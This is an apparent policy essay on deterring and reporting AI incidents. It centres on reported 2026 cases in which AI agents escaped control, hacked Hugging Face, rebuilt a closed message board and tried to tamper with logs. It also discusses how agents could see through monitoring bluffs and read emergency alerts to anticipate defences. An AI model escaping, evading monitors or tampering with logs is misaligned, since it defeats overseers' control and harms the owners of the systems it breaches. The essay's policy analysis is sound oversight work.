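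Nobody knows whether current systems weigh consequences in this way. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and a system that persists out of something like habit may not respond to a new threat. A system that does weigh consequences might respond to a warning about monitoring by avoiding the monitors. The agents in July tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt. After OpenAI closed their message board on 5 and 6 July, agents had set up another by the 8th, an example of displacement that happened without any warning.

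One agent stayed out of the attack. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, it called another agent's activity malicious. The quoted reasoning is about the activity rather than the risk of getting caught, so moral objection seems a likelier explanation than deterrence. This suggests that training systems to refuse such work may be more effective than threatening them.

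The third condition failed in this case. Staff traced the agents' activity on 27 June and let the test continue. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security, the company detected an escape within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours. A system that knew this record and judged it accurately would have had little reason to expect anyone to stop it.

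A developer also has options against an AI system that officials lack against a bomber. It can retrain the system, cut off its access or switch it off, so it has less need to deter the system by changing its expectations. Deterrence matters mainly if those controls fail, and by then the developer's threats may be hard to carry out.

### What carries over from terrorism alerts

Bluffs about monitoring might fail quickly against AI systems. The station official could announce guards she didn't have because the attacker could not check. But a developer can run the same system thousands of times, and agents that share messages, as these did, could compare what happened when they broke a rule. Hidden checks may still work as they did at the ten stations, if there are enough of them. They can catch even a system that doesn't weigh the risk of being caught.

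A quiet month after a terrorism alert may mean that the attacker is waiting. An AI system that never reads the alert can't wait for it to end, so a quiet month is more likely to mean that the fix worked, the danger was exaggerated, or nobody noticed or disclosed the next incident. The last possibility is serious. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, the company had made 27 such incidents public. The court has not tested these claims, and the figure of 80 counts losses of control, not successful attacks.

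Credibility still matters for the human audiences. An outside investigation is better evidence than a company's own account, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warning signs of May and June fell outside that period. A reader commenting on the investigation wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators get, by law if necessary.

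### The cost of being the one who warns

Companies and their employees have reasons to keep quiet. Caviola and colleagues also found this fear of blame for a false alarm among AI researchers, local policymakers and legal experts, and in both American and Chinese samples. People were more reluctant to warn when they would be the only one doing so, and when the risk was speculative and lacked objective evidence.

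An engineer who thinks that the next model might escape is in that position. After a break-in she has evidence, so she should find it easier to speak, but her company now has to worry that its disclosures will be used against it. OpenAI had called the July attack a "warning shot", and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California drew on the company's own disclosures in suing it. Altman complained in November that people accuse his company of trying to capture regulators if it talks about danger, and beg it not to kill everyone if it talks only about progress. The incentive he describes is real, although he has an interest in saying so and part of California's case is that OpenAI disclosed too little.

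Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company 5 in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding it costs 20 if the truth comes out. The company saves money by hiding it whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. If it can instead report confidentially to a regulator at a cost of 1, hiding pays only when that chance is below 5%. Heavier penalties for concealment would also lower this threshold.

Caviola and colleagues suggest anonymous warning systems for experts. Anonymity would help an engineer with a general worry more than one who describes a particular incident, because only a few people may have known about the incident. Legal protection is therefore still important, and California's is limited. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the law passed, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

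### Confidential incident reports

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with such a law. The European Union's AI Act also imposes reporting duties, which are detailed in a code of practice that companies can sign.

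| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Not yet in force | In force |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | State officials | The EU's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. Before SB 53 passed, legislators narrowed some of its categories to events that cause harm, and the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes events that could have caused harm. This definition suits the problem better. If one escape in 80 injures somebody, a rule limited to injuries gives the state one report, after the injury, and none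 about the 79 earlier escapes that might have shown how to prevent it.

In September OpenAI said the AI world lacked standards for when and how to share misalignment incidents, and promised a framework. The Next Web pointed out that the company had already signed the EU's code. Both points have some merit, because a duty to report serious incidents doesn't settle what to do when an agent merely uses a website in a way nobody intended.

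OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked California for wider reporting, including of cases where models bypass restrictions or exceed their authority. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on their proposals, says Anthropic also wants developers to publish risk reports at least twice a year, covering internal models that are much more capable than the public ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

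A confidential report can include records that a company would never publish, such as an agent's full reasoning, without teaching imitators anything or alarming the public. But it reaches only the government. If OpenAI had told only the state in July, other AI companies might not have known to check their own records. The sensible order is to notify affected owners immediately, report to the government within days, and publish once the flaws are fixed. The law should require the first two steps, because the people who benefit from them have no other way to find out.

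Confidentiality also depends on the government choosing not to publish what companies tell it. OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 incidents to the Attorney General's Office, which published it in the lawsuit. The figure came from an investigation rather than a routine incident report, but a company will remember that it was published when deciding how much to put in its next report.

### An emergency alert for AI

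An emergency alert sent to every phone would make sense only if recipients could do something useful within hours. They might be able to if, for example, AI agents were taking over accounts at a bank and customers could stop them by locking their cards. In most cases, the useful action is to isolate the system, which few people can do.

OpenAI's proposal to California would divide the duty to shut systems down among developers, companies that supply computing power and businesses that deploy the models, according to what each controls. A private emergency alert would naturally go to those companies. A public alert would be needed for systems they could not stop, such as copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

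The escaped AI system could also read the alert. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, got into its internal messaging service too. If a company sent an alert through a service the system can read, the system would learn which defences to expect, so companies should agree on a separate channel before they need it.
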